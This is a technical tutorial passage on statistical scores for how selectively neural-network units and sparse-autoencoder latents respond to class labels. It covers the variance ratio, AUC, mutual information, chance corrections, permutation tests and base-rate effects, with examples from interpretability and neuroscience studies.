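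A unit with class means of 10 and 9 and a standard deviation of 0.1 in each class has an index of 1/19, or 0.05. Its between-class variance is 0.25 and its within-class variance is 0.01, so its variance ratio is 0.25/0.26, or 0.96. If the activations are roughly normal, a threshold at 9.5 would almost never give the wrong class, because it lies five standard deviations from both means.

The index gives this unit a low score because it measures activations from zero. Subtracting 9 from every activation would raise the index to 1 without changing how well the unit separates the classes. The next layer can usually cancel a constant like this by adjusting its offset, so the low score is weak evidence about whether the unit is useful. Measuring from zero makes more sense for sparse latents, since zero means the latent is inactive. Even then, the index doesn't show what share of the class's examples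 activate the latent.

With more than two classes, the index also favors features that single out one of them. For example, a latent might have a constant activation within each of ten equally common languages, at 1 in the first, 2 in the second, and so on up to 10. This latent identifies every language perfectly and has a variance ratio of 1, but its index is (10 − 5)/(10 + 5), or 0.33.

Morcos and colleagues acknowledged that a unit with a little information about every class would have a low index, so they repeated their analyses with mutual information, which does not have this limitation. Units in image classifiers trained with batch normalization, which standardizes a unit's values during training, had a lower index on the whole but more mutual information with the class than units in classifiers trained without it. Someone using only the index would have concluded that they carried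 less information about the class.

### Scores that use the order of the activations

Precision among the top activations is the fraction of a feature's K strongest activations that come from inputs in the class. Activations below that cutoff don't affect it, so a feature can have perfect precision while missing nearly all of the class, as long as its K strongest activations all come from class members.

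*Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (Beattie, Stevens and colleagues, 2025) compared autoencoder latents with 16,384 clusters of similar image patches. Among the 16 most active patches, precision averaged 0.80 for the clusters and 0.75 for the latents. But the best latent for each class had a mean average precision of 0.22, compared with 0.03 for the best cluster. A cluster can consist almost entirely of road patches and still contain only a small part of the road in the dataset.

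Average precision takes the whole class into account. It sorts the inputs from most to least active, calculates the precision at each member of the class, and averages the results. If a class's three members occupy positions 1, 2 and 5, the average precision is (1/1 + 2/2 + 3/5)/3, or 0.87. The score drops when members of the class appear far down the list.

The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the probability that a random member of the class has a higher activation than a random input outside it, with ties counting as half. The curve plots the share of the class above each threshold against the share of other inputs above it. AUC also equals the Mann–Whitney U statistic divided by the number of pairs of one class member and one other input, where U counts the pairs in which the class member has the higher activation. An AUC of 0.5 means that neither group tends to have higher activations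 than the other, and 0 or 1 means perfect separation.

These three scores depend only on how the inputs rank by activation, so taking the logarithm of the activations doesn't change the scores. The spiky latent has an AUC of 1 on either scale, so AUC can rank it above a feature with a higher variance ratio. For example, suppose a feature has two equally common, normally distributed classes whose means are two within-class standard deviations apart. Its ratio is 0.50, compared with 0.26 for the spiky latent's raw activations, but its AUC is 0.92.

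Beattie's group rescaled AUC to 2|AUC − 0.5|, so that separation in either direction counts, and used it to find traits that distinguish butterflies of two species that mimic each other. Using only subspecies labels, they ranked autoencoder latents for three pairs of subspecies, and an expert examined the top five for each pair. In every pair, three to five of these latents, including the top one, matched a known diagnostic trait. The group did not compare AUC with other ways of ranking the latents, so the variance ratio might have worked just as well.

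### Mutual information

Mutual information measures how much the activation reduces uncertainty about the class:

I = H(C) − H(C | X)

H(C) is the entropy of the class, which is the sum of −P·log₂P over the class probabilities P. H(C | X) is the average entropy that remains once the activation X is known. For two equally common classes, H(C) is 1 bit, so a feature whose activation determines the class has 1 bit of mutual information with it.

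Mutual information can detect differences between classes that do not affect their means. In the earlier example, where one class has activations of 0 and 2 in equal numbers and the other is always 1, the variance ratio is 0 and AUC is 0.5, but the mutual information is 1 bit. However, mutual information does not measure how easily a later layer could use the relationship. It is also harder to calculate, because a researcher has to estimate whole distributions from a finite sample, for instance by sorting the activations into bins.

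The table shows how eight scores rate four features on 500 French texts and 500 non-French texts. The rare latent has activation 1 on five French texts and 0 on every other text. The narrow latent is the precise one from the previous section, active on 50 French texts and no others. The loose latent is the imprecise one, active on 300 French texts and 150 non-French texts. The steady unit has means of 10 and 9 with a standard deviation of 0.1, as before. For precision, a random draw breaks ties at the cutoff. For average precision, tied texts enter the list as one block.

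| Score | Rare latent | Narrow latent | Loose latent | Steady unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance ratio | 0.005 | 0.053 | 0.091 | 0.96 |
| F-statistic | 5 | 55 | 100 | 24,950 |
| Difference of means | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Class selectivity index | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| Precision among the top 50 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Average precision | 0.505 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| AUC | 0.505 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
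| Mutual information (bits) | 0.005 | 0.052 | 0.067 | 1.00 |

Only the class selectivity index and precision rank the features differently from the variance ratio. The index puts the steady unit last, and precision ranks the narrow latent above the loose one. Precision also depends on the cutoff. For the rare latent, it falls from 1 among the top five texts to 0.55 among the top 50.

### Comparisons on AlexNet and Pythia

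Researchers have seen such disagreements in real networks. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) compared several scores on AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. They randomly selected 233 feature maps from its last convolutional layer, 2,738 units from the next layer (fc6) and 2,239 units from the layer after that (fc7). They recorded how each responded to 721,536 photographs that AlexNet had correctly sorted into a thousand classes.

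In fc7, 1,487 units had a class selectivity index above 0.9, about two thirds of the sample. Only 14 had a precision above 0.9 among their 60 most active images. The unit with the highest index, 0.94, had a precision of 0.11 among its top 100. Across units, the correlation between the index and precision was 0.38.

The index often did not distinguish one class from the others. In fc7, it averaged 0.85 for each unit's best class and 0.83 for the second best. One unit scored 0.81 for both maypoles and chainsaws, but the most common class among the images that activated it most was orangutans. When a unit is inactive on most images, its overall mean activation is very low, so several unrelated classes can have means many times higher.

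A unit in fc6 that seemed to be a monarch butterfly detector had an index of 0.92, and 59 of the 60 images that activated it most showed monarchs. But the dataset had 1,241 monarchs, so a threshold that admits only those 60 images has a hit rate of 5 per cent. Another unit had an index of 0.90 and a precision of 0.97, and 8 per cent of the monarch images activated it more than any image of another class did. No other unit in the sample had a higher percentage for any class.

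Gale and colleagues also looked for the threshold with the highest informedness, which is the hit rate minus the share of other images above the threshold. The highest value for the fc6 unit was 0.82. By their count, more than 99 per cent of the images above this threshold were false alarms. That figure overstates how poorly the unit separates monarchs from other images, because monarchs made up only 0.17 per cent of the dataset. If a tenth of the other images are above a threshold, they outnumber all the monarchs in the dataset by nearly 60 to one. The variance ratio would also be low for this unit, partly because the class is so rare. A rough calculation from the published figures gives about 0.08, assuming that activations on other images fall off exponentially.

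Gale and colleagues concluded that networks of this kind do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers. Some units in newer language models are much better detectors, at least for more common classes. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) used one neuron in a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model to pick out JavaScript from functions in six programming languages. JavaScript made up about 6 per cent of the text. They selected functions by mean activation, highest first, until they had as much text as the JavaScript subset. The selection had an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and hit rate) of 0.98.

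In their 2023 study of Pythia, Gurnee and colleagues tested ranking methods by how well the selected neurons could predict a label. In each of seven models, they selected one to eight neurons for each of more than 100 yes-or-no labels and trained a classifier on them. The table gives the average F1 on new data, using the best layer for each model and label.

| How the neurons were selected | F1 with one neuron | F1 with eight neurons | Seconds |
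|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.832 | 0.890 | 0.29 |
| F-statistic | 0.832 | 0.890 | 0.30 |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.886 | 32.2 |
| Coefficients of a classifier trained on many neurons | 0.818 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
| Search for the best combination | 0.831 | 0.902 | 53.0 |
| Random choice | 0.573 | 0.755 | 0.26 |

F ranks neurons in the same order as the variance ratio, so its row also shows how the ratio would have performed. F did as well as any other method at finding a single neuron. Methods that evaluated neurons together were slightly better at choosing eight, presumably because they could avoid neurons that repeated the same information.

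This test of the F-statistic depended partly on another measure, the difference of means. To save computing time, Gurnee and colleagues first kept only the 1,024 neurons with the largest difference of means in each layer, and only 50 for the search. A layer of the largest model in their study has 16,384 neurons, so F could not identify a selective neuron with a small scale among the other 15,360. The methods may also have chosen different neurons despite their equal averages. But mutual information took about a hundred times as long as F and brought no gain, so there was little reason to prefer it for these labels.

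### Scores in recent use

Researchers still haven't settled on one score for selectivity. In *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (January 2026), Knauer and Rodner built two scores, saliency and selectivity, from mutual information and applied them to TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. For each neuron and concept, they found the share of all neurons with at least as much mutual information with that concept. The negative logarithm of this share is the neuron's surprisal for that concept, their measure of saliency. Selectivity is the surprisal for one concept divided by the neuron's total surprisal over all concepts.

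The concepts were diagnostic codes for emergency patients. One neuron had a surprisal of 6.13 for congenital malformations, ranking it about fifth among 2,304 neurons, and a selectivity of 0.73, the highest found. Another had the maximum surprisal of 7.74 for transport accidents but a selectivity of only 0.30, because it was also unusually informative about other codes. The variance ratio for a single label cannot show whether a feature is also informative about other labels, but a researcher could compare the feature's ratios across labels in the same way.

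Both scores also have drawbacks. Surprisal depends only on a neuron's rank, so the neuron with the most information about a concept gets the maximum score even if it has very little. Knauer and Rodner note that selectivity tends to be higher when the list of concepts is shorter. They found that the neurons with the best balance of the two scores were statistically significant in only two of their four prediction tasks.

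Average precision is still used for language models. Harada and Hamada (2026), in *Psychological Concept Neurons*, used it to find neurons in Llama 3 that respond to descriptions of one of the "Big Five" personality traits. They computed it from each neuron's value before the nonlinear function, and these values can be negative. Average precision and the variance ratio both handle negative values, but such values can push the class selectivity index outside its usual range or make its denominator zero. The dataset was a questionnaire with 60 statements spread over five traits, and the model has hundreds of thousands of neurons, so some would probably score highly by chance.

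Another approach doesn't use class labels. Dravid and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the 20 images that most activated a neuron in a vision model and asked whether the images shared a single coherent visual feature. This can identify a concept that nobody thought to label, but like precision, it doesn't account for weaker activations.

Their JavaScript experiment shows how much this can matter. They picked two neurons whose most active contexts a language model had described as related to JavaScript. One was the neuron with an F1 of 0.98. The other had an F1 of 0.09, barely above the 0.06 for a random selection, and seemed to respond to web programming more broadly.

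Some researchers combine several scores. Zhou (2026), in *FearCaut-Qwen*, looked for neurons associated with fear in Qwen2.5-VL, an open model that processes text and images, using pictures labeled as fearful, happy, sad or neutral. Four scores each produced a ranking:

- Cohen's d between fearful and neutral images
- the mean on fearful images minus the overall mean, divided by the overall standard deviation
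- how often the neuron was among the most active 1 per cent in its layer on fearful images, compared with the other classes
- an entropy score for how well the activation, sorted into ten bins, predicts the class

The method averages each neuron's positions in the four rankings and keeps the neurons with the best averages.

The square of the second score equals η²(1 − p)/p, where p is the base rate of the class and η² is the variance ratio for "fearful or not". The four classes were equally common, so the size of the score is √3 times η. Its sign shows whether fear raises or lowers the activation. Cohen's d can rank neurons differently because it leaves out the happy and sad images. A neuron that responds to any strong emotion could have a high d but a much lower variance ratio.

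Zhou found almost no overlap between the neurons that the four scores ranked highest. For any two scores, at most 3 per cent of the neurons selected by either were selected by both. Zhou takes this as evidence that the scores capture different senses of sensitivity to emotion. Part of the disagreement might instead come from the formula for the entropy score. It includes a factor meant to show whether the neuron favors fear, but as printed, this factor is zero for every neuron. The code may use a different formula, or rounding errors may decide the sign.

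### Variance explained by a reconstruction

Papers on sparse autoencoders often report "variance explained" without using any labels. They mean the share of the variance in a layer's activations that the autoencoder reproduces:

1 − (sum of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (sum of ‖x − x̄‖²)

Here x is the layer's activation vector for one input, x̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of it, x̄ is the mean vector, and double bars denote the length of a vector. This quantity has the same form as the between-class variance ratio, but it measures how well all the latents together predict the whole vector, whereas the ratio measures how well a label predicts one feature.

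An autoencoder can reconstruct activations well without having a latent that matches a given label. In the study by Beattie and colleagues, a standard autoencoder explained 83 per cent of the variance in an image model's activations. A variant that trains nested sets of latents, with far fewer active at once, explained only 41 per cent. But the variant had a latent with an average precision of at least 0.3 for 40.5 per cent of the object classes, compared with 26.4 per cent for the standard autoencoder.

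The reconstruction figure can also depend on the software. Some code divides the squared error by the squared distance from the mean for each input separately, averages these fractions, and subtracts the average from 1. Suppose four activations are −3, −1, 1 and 3, and each reconstruction is off by 1. The formula above gives 1 − 4/20, or 80 per cent. Averaging the fractions gives 44 per cent, because the same error counts for more when an activation is close to the mean.

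## Computing a ranking from a finite sample

A program can compute the between-class variance ratio for every feature in one pass over the data, without storing the activations. Deciding how far to trust the top-ranked features is harder, because among thousands of features, some will correlate with the label by chance.

### The algorithm

1. Hold back some of the inputs, perhaps a third, before computing any scores.
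2. Go through the other inputs one at a time. For each input, add one to the count of its class. For each feature, add the activation to that class's running sum, and its square to that class's running sum of squares.
3. Compute each feature's ratio from these totals.
4. Remove features whose activation never changes, and sort the rest by ratio.
5. Compute the ratios of the top features again on the held-out inputs.

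For one feature, let nₖ and Sₖ be the count and the sum in class k, and let N, S and Q be the count, the sum and the sum of squares over all classes. Then

between-class sum of squares = S₁²/n₁ + S₂²/n₂ + … − S²/N

total sum of squares = Q − S²/N

In the example with eight texts, the activations add up to 20 on the French texts and 4 on the others, and the squares of all eight add up to 108. The between-class sum of squares is 400/4 + 16/4 − 576/8 = 32, and the total is 108 − 576/8 = 36, as before.

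With 16,384 latents and ten classes, the program keeps 327,680 running totals, regardless of how many texts it reads. Latents at zero add nothing to these totals, so the program can skip them.

Rounding can make the subtraction inaccurate. If a feature has a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 0.1, its mean square is 1,000,000.01. Single-precision numbers of that size are about 0.06 apart, so the variance of 0.01 is lost. Double precision usually solves this. Subtracting a rough mean from every activation beforehand also works, since a shift doesn't change the ratio.

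Gurnee and colleagues kept running totals of this kind when they compared neurons between copies of GPT-2 on 100 million tokens. At four bytes per number, the activations of one medium-sized copy would fill about 39 terabytes. (Their paper gives 36 petabytes for two copies, which looks like a slip for terabytes.)

### Several hundred labels for GPT-2

Running totals also let you add labels with little extra computation. Each new yes-or-no label needs only one more sum per feature, because subtracting that sum from the overall sum gives the sum for the other class. This let Gurnee and colleagues score their GPT-2 neurons against several hundred automatic labels in 2024.

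The neurons for particular words or word pieces were mostly in the first two layers. For 18 of the 26 letters of the alphabet, the team found a neuron that recurred in the other copies. Neurons for negation, plurals and verb forms appeared throughout the network. Topics were harder to test for because software cannot label them as easily as digits or capital letters, so the team used the source of each text and a set of topics they had named by hand. They found neurons for places in Canada, Japan and Latin America, and many that were active on non-English text. They thought these labels missed many other interpretable neurons.

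They also ran the tests on the neurons' output weights. For each neuron, they calculated how much it raises or lowers each vocabulary token's score as the next token. They then treated these effects as the activations and the vocabulary as the inputs. One neuron raised the scores of whole numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly years, and another lowered the scores of tokens with an opening parenthesis. Neurons that suppress a group of tokens were active far more often when the next token came from that group. A neuron can therefore score well on the label "the next token is a year" while making years less likely.

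The paper doesn't mention checking these label scores with shuffled labels or held-out text, but chance should have had little influence with this much text. Even with a million independent tokens, the highest of several hundred thousand scores produced by chance alone would be around 0.00002. Chance matters much more in the many rankings that use only a few hundred inputs.

### The ratio expected by chance

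Even when a feature is unrelated to the label, its class means differ slightly in any sample, and these differences count as between-class variance in the ratio.

To find the size of this effect, suppose we shuffle the labels at random among N inputs in K classes. Write s² for the total sum of squares divided by N − 1. The mean of n inputs drawn at random from the N has a variance of (s²/n)(1 − n/N). A class of size n contributes n times its squared distance from the overall mean, which is s²(1 − n/N) on average. The fractions n/N add up to 1 over the classes, so the contributions add up to s²(K − 1). Dividing by the total, s²(N − 1), gives an expected ratio of

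(K − 1)/(N − 1)

This result is exact for any activations and any class sizes. With ten classes and 200 inputs, the expected ratio is 9/199, or 0.045. It rises to 0.50 with a hundred classes and the same 200 inputs, and falls to 0.0009 with ten classes and 10,000 inputs.

### Epsilon squared and omega squared

Two standard corrections subtract the part expected by chance. Let W be the within-class sum of squares divided by N − K. Then

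ε² = [between-class sum of squares − (K − 1)W] / total sum of squares

ω² = [between-class sum of squares − (K − 1)W] / (total sum of squares + W)

Epsilon squared rescales η² so that the chance level becomes zero and a perfect score stays at one. It equals (η² − c)/(1 − c), where c = (K − 1)/(N − 1) is the chance level. A feature that scores below the chance level gets a negative value. For the latent in the eight-text example, η² is 0.89, ε² is 0.87 and ω² is 0.85.

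In *Demystifying Omega Squared*, a practical guide for psychologists, Kroes and Finley (2025) recommend omega squared. They trace epsilon squared to a 1935 paper by Kelley and omega squared to a 1963 textbook by Hays. In one of their examples, the correction lowers the score from 0.075 to 0.047. Few psychologists use omega squared. When Kroes and Finley searched a database for publications from 2019 and 2020, they found 454 that mentioned the symbol for eta squared and 18 that mentioned the symbol for omega squared.

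Okada (2013) compared the three measures in *IS OMEGA SQUARED LESS BIASED?*, using a million simulated datasets per condition. Epsilon squared had the least bias, contrary to common belief, while omega squared had the smallest root mean squared error. Eta squared varied least from sample to sample but was considerably biased in small samples. For ranking features, the choice between epsilon squared and omega squared hardly matters. With ten classes and 200 inputs, both reduce a ratio of 0.100 to 0.057.

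Neither correction changes the order of the features when they are all scored on the same label and inputs. Epsilon squared subtracts the same constant from every ratio and divides by another. Omega squared can be written as a/(a + N), where a = (K − 1)(F − 1), so it rises with the F-statistic, which ranks features in the same order as the ratio. The corrections can change the order when K or N differs. For example, with 200 inputs, a latent might score 0.10 on a label with ten classes and 0.08 on a yes-or-no label. The corrected scores are 0.057 and 0.075, so the yes-or-no label is the better match.

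The bootstrap is another way to correct the ratio's bias. A program draws many new samples from the data with replacement and computes the ratio in each. The average of these ratios minus the original ratio estimates the bias, which the program then subtracts from the original ratio. Liu (2022), in *Bias Correction for Eta Squared in One-Way ANOVA*, found very little bias left after such a correction, which makes no assumption about how the data are distributed. Because the estimated bias depends on each feature's distribution, the correction can change the order of features with nearly equal scores. It also repeats the whole calculation hundreds of times, so it makes more sense for a short list of features than for a million latents.

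### The best of many features

All these corrections adjust for the bias of an average feature, but people use a ranking to find the features with the highest ratios. Suppose an autoencoder has 16,384 latents that are independent of each other and of the label, with roughly normal activations. With two equally common classes and 200 texts, the average ratio is 0.005, but the highest is typically about 0.08. Epsilon squared lowers that maximum only to about 0.077.

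The highest score produced by chance grows slowly with the number of features and falls quickly with the number of inputs. With 12 million latents instead of 16,384, it would be about 0.14. With 2,000 texts instead of 200, it would be about 0.008.

Latents that are rarely active can look selective by chance. If each of the 16,384 latents had activation 1 on ten of the 200 texts, chosen at random, about 25 would be active on only one class. These would have a perfect class selectivity index and perfect precision among their ten most active texts. Their variance ratio would be only 0.053, so ranking by the ratio is less likely to place such latents near the top.

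A permutation test finds the chance level for a particular dataset. The researcher shuffles the labels, recomputes every feature's ratio and records the highest. After a thousand shuffles, the value that only 5 per cent of these maxima exceed can serve as a cutoff. For the 16,384 normal latents, this cutoff would be about 0.10. The test also works if the features are correlated, because shuffling the labels doesn't change the activations. With 200 texts, the test takes little compute, since each shuffle changes only the class sums.

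Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, ran such a test on about 32,000 latents of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model. They compared answers to introspective questions that used philosophical vocabulary with answers to practical requests, such as recipes. Their statistic was the difference of class means rather than the variance ratio. Over 200 shuffles, the largest difference averaged 1.43 and never reached 31.55, the largest difference with the real labels. The latent with that difference ranked 15th in their main ranking, which used another score, and the top-ranked latent had a difference of 11.87, also well above the chance maxima. A selective latent with small activations could easily miss a cutoff based on the difference of means. Using the ratio in the same test would avoid this.

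A researcher can also apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of features. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, required a corrected p-value of at most 0.01 and a Cohen's d of at least 0.3. With two equally common classes, this d corresponds to a variance ratio of about 0.02. A minimum effect size is useful because even a negligible difference can pass a significance test in a large sample. Meeting both thresholds still did not show that a latent represented what its label suggested. In one configuration that ranked latents by AUC, a further check classified all five context-dependent candidates for "reasoning" as confounds.

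Some researchers accept a few false findings to get a longer list. In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) looked for latents related to positive or negative sentiment in 4,096 sentences from movie reviews. The method creates a synthetic copy of each latent that has the same correlations with the other latents but no connection of its own to the label. A classifier receives both, and each latent's score is the size of its weight minus the size of its copy's weight. A latent with no real signal is as likely to have a negative score as a positive one, so the number of strongly negative scores gives an estimate of how many strongly positive scores are due to chance. With a target of 10 per cent false findings, the method selected 129 of the 512 latents.

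A latent that carries relevant signal can still fail this test if the signal is weak or if another latent already supplies the same information. The result therefore doesn't support Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75 per cent carry no signal relevant to the task. For example, a near-copy of the best latent might fail the test but would rank second by the variance ratio.

The held-out check in the last step of the algorithm is simpler. On 200 new texts, the top latent's expected score is 0.005 if its 0.08 was luck, while a latent with a true ratio of 0.5 should score close to 0.5 again. If only the top twenty latents go on to the second sample, there are also fewer comparisons to correct for, and the 5 per cent cutoff falls from 0.10 to about 0.045.

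Without held-out data, the top-ranked features are only candidates. In *When Language Describes the Impossible*, Lee (2026) searched 16,384 latents of Google's Gemma 3 4B for ones that distinguish paradoxes, contradictions, open conceptual questions and coherent statements. Lee used the same small set of 85 prompts to select and plot the latents, so the paper calls the results candidates. One latent was active on three of the 32 paradoxes (9 per cent) and on nothing else. If a latent is active on three of the 85 prompts at random, there is a 5 per cent chance that all three are paradoxes.

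### How neuroscientists handle the same problem

Neuroscientists who record from many neurons at once have long had this problem, and they often use omega squared. Watanabe, Hirata and Suzuki (2026), in *Reversed functional gradient in primate prefrontal cortex*, recorded 2,072 neurons in their first monkey experiment. They computed partial omega squared, which accounts for other task variables, in overlapping 200-millisecond windows. They then averaged it over all neurons in a region and compared the result with averages from 10,000 shuffles of the condition labels, correcting for the number of windows.

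The correction for bias matters for an average like this because averaging over more neurons does not reduce the bias. The monkeys had to remember one of six locations, so with 300 trials the uncorrected ratio would average about 0.017 in neurons that carry no information about location.

Watanabe and colleagues included every neuron they recorded and criticise earlier studies for often analysing only neurons with strong responses to the task. In another experiment, they selected neurons whose activity fell from the first reward to the eighth. They point out that testing for this fall in the selected neurons would be double-dipping, because the selection guarantees the fall. Reporting a top latent's score on the data used to rank it is the same mistake.

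Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced neural plasticity in monkey TE compared to TEO during learning*, used omega squared to measure how strongly neurons in two visual areas, TE and TEO, distinguished cat-like from dog-like images. The average rose over days of training in TE but not in TEO. This average is probably too high, because it included only neurons that had already passed a significance test for category. The rise is more convincing, since the same selection applied every day and a decoder trained on all the neurons showed it too. Wang and colleagues also used shuffled data to test each neuron's AUC and the accuracy of their decoders.

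*Subcortical correlates of consciousness with human single neuron recordings* (2025) compares the number of selective neurons with the numbers found in 1,000 label permutations. For a ranking, the equivalent would be to count the latents that score above 0.05 with real and with shuffled labels. A much higher count with the real labels shows that some of the latents are truly selective, but doesn't identify which ones. *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces* (2025) applies the same shuffled labels to neurons from the same session, which preserves the correlations between them.

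### Tokens from the same text

The formulas for chance assume that the inputs are independent. Tokens from the same text are not independent, because they share a language, a subject and an author, so counting each token as a separate input overstates the effective sample size.

For example, suppose 200 texts of 500 tokens each fall into ten classes, and a feature's activations on tokens from the same text have an intraclass correlation of 0.1. If the 100,000 tokens were independent, the expected ratio by chance would be 9/99,999, or 0.00009. But all tokens in a text share a label. Differences between texts account for about 10 per cent of the variance, and labels would explain on average 9/199 of that by chance. The expected ratio is therefore about 0.0046, roughly fifty times the value for independent tokens.

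The remedy is to shuffle the labels of whole texts and, when holding out data, to keep all the tokens of a text on the same side of the split. Related texts should also stay together. Lee's 85 prompts came from 17 families, each with a statement, three rewordings and a coherent control. When training classifiers to detect coherence, Lee kept each family together and shuffled labels only within families. The search for individual latents did neither, so the three paradoxes that activated the seemingly specific latent could be versions of a single one.

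The test by Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen has a similar weakness. They collected 100 answers to each of 40 prompts but shuffled the answers individually. Shuffling whole prompts would have produced larger differences by chance. Their observed maximum was 22 times the average maximum from their shuffles, so it would probably still have exceeded what chance would produce.

Labels such as "this token contains a digit" change within a text, so they cannot be shuffled one whole text at a time. Calcium recordings from neurons pose a similar problem, because each signal takes a few seconds to fade and neighbouring samples overlap. *Reliable Inference of the Encoding of Task States by Individual Neurons* (2026) compares several ways to shuffle such data. One moves whole chunks of signal, and another slides the entire recording by a random amount relative to the task. A text's labels could likewise slide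 along its tokens, with those pushed off the end wrapping around to the start. This would break the match between labels and activations while preserving most of the structure in both.

### Extreme activations

A few huge values can dominate the total variance, as with the spiky latent in the earlier examples. Such values are common in language models, where researchers call them massive activations. They occur in a few coordinates of a layer at a few token positions, often the first.

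In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that 70 to 99.9 per cent of the variance in the middle layers of ten language models lay along a single direction. They ranked autoencoder latents by how much the model's predictions worsened when each latent was set to zero. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 most important latents had no counterpart in a second autoencoder trained from a different starting point, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random. An autoencoder can rebuild the dominant direction from many combinations of latents, and each training run produces a different one. When Delisle and Tan removed this direction before training and added it back to the reconstruction afterwards, the share of top latents that recurred in the affected models rose from 4 to 39.5 per cent before the change to 73 to 99.5 per cent after it.

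Their study concerns importance, but massive activations can also distort label scores. Suppose a feature has activation 1 on French tokens and 0 on others, except that it jumps to 1,000 on the first token of every text. If half the texts are French and each has 500 tokens, the variance ratio over tokens is about 0.0001. Without the first tokens, it is 1. Averaging over each text would also give 1, because the jump adds about the same amount to the average of every text of this length. Taking the maximum would give 1,000 for every text and hide the difference between French and other texts.

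Leaving out the first token is therefore a sensible default, and Gurnee and colleagues excluded beginning-of-sequence, padding and newline tokens when they compared neurons. But this is not always enough: Delisle and Tan found that excluding the first position cut the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97 to 3 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B, while in Qwen 2.5 7B the share remained at 99.7 per cent.

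Another option is the logarithm from the earlier examples, log(1 + x), which reduces 1,000 to 6.9. It raises the ratio in the example from 0.0001 to 0.58, even with the first tokens included. Lee ranked latents by the mean of this logarithm. Several of the candidates active on nearly every prompt still correlated with the overall size of the layer's activation vector, at up to 0.91, so a logarithm doesn't remove every effect of scale. It is also undefined for values of −1 or below, which can occur in units measured before their nonlinear function. A researcher who tries several scales and keeps the most appealing ranking is again selecting on luck, unless the held-out data weren't used to make the choice.

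## How rare classes lower the score

Collecting more texts makes a ranking less subject to chance, but the ratio still depends on the base rate of the class. The same latent can score 0.50 in one dataset and 0.04 in another just because French texts are much rarer in the second.

### The formula for two classes

With a base rate of p, the between-class variance is p(1 − p) times the squared gap between the class means. The ratio doesn't depend on a feature's scale, so we can measure activations in within-class standard deviations. The within-class variance is then 1 and the gap is Cohen's d, which gives

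η² = p(1 − p)d² / [1 + p(1 − p)d²]

The factor p(1 − p) peaks at 0.25, when the classes are equally common. For a rare class it is close to p, so the ratio is roughly pd² as long as the result is small. The table shows the ratio for d = 2. The last column assumes normally distributed activations with the same variance in both classes and a threshold halfway between the means.

| Base rate | Ratio | Share of texts above the threshold that belong to the class |
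|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 84% |
| 0.1 | 0.26 | 37% |
| 0.01 | 0.038 | 5% |
| 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.5% |

In every row, 84 per cent of the class and 16 per cent of the other texts lie above the threshold.

The last row also describes one class among a thousand equally common ones. If a unit has the same mean on 999 classes and a mean two within-class standard deviations higher on the remaining class, its ratio for that class is 0.004. A ratio of 0.50 would require a gap of about 32 standard deviations. Scoring the unit against the full thousand-class label also gives 0.004, because the other 999 means are equal. With 50 inputs per class, a unit unrelated to the classes would have an average ratio of 0.02 on that label by chance.

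The monarch butterfly unit in AlexNet, with an estimated ratio of about 0.08, looks stronger given how rare monarchs are. At their base rate of 0.17 per cent, that ratio corresponds to a d of about 7.

### Labels with different base rates

Ratios for two labels are not comparable if the labels' base rates differ a lot. Suppose half the texts in a dataset are French and 1 per cent are Welsh. A latent with a d of 1 for French scores 0.20, while a latent with a d of 4 for Welsh scores 0.14, even though it separates its class far better.

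Psychologists have the same problem with the point-biserial correlation r, whose square equals the between-class variance ratio when there are two classes. McGrath and Meyer (2006), in *When Effect Sizes Disagree*, compared r with Cohen's d. A d of 0.80, which psychologists conventionally call large, gives an r of 0.37 when the groups are equal, 0.33 when one group is a quarter of the sample and 0.11 when it is 2 per cent. Tests that distinguish people with dementia from healthy people had an average d of 1.87. That would give an r of 0.68 (a ratio of 0.47) if half the people tested had dementia, but an r of 0.30 (a ratio of 0.09) at the 3 per cent rate found among people over 65.

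Merging two classes can raise r above its value for either one. In another of McGrath and Meyer's examples, two groups of students faked mental illness on a personality test, and researchers compared their answers with those of psychiatric patients. Averaged over eight indicators, d was 1.98 for one group, 2.39 for the other and 2.20 for both together. But r was 0.39 and 0.49 for the separate groups and 0.54 for the merged one, because merging raised the share of fakers from 5 or 6 per cent to 11 per cent. Similarly, r could rise if a researcher compared Canadian French texts with English ones, then added European French texts to the Canadian French class.

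Canadian prison records show how strong the effect can be across many labels. Officers assess people entering federal prison on 109 yes-or-no items and rate their overall risk as low, moderate or high. In data on 60,415 people, items with base rates further from 50 per cent tended to have lower correlations (r) with the risk rating. The correlation between a base rate's distance from 50 per cent and the item's r was −0.81, so base rates accounted for about two thirds of the variance in r. The same distance had a correlation of only −0.19 with the area under the ROC curve (AUC).

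Two of the items show the difference. A previous violent offence applied to half the people and had an r of 0.40 and an AUC of 0.71. A previous offence against a disabled or infirm victim applied to 0.6 per cent and had a similar AUC, 0.72, but an r of only 0.06. The corresponding variance ratios are 0.16 and 0.004. Part of the remaining link between AUC and base rates may be real, since officers might be unsure how to weigh something they rarely see.

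The best score for a rare label can also be low because the autoencoder has no latent for it. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) matched latents with the attributes of birds in photographs. None of the four images retrieved with the latent matched to purple underparts showed them. The dataset has very few photographs of birds with purple underparts, probably too few for the autoencoder to learn a latent for the attribute.

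### When the order of features changes

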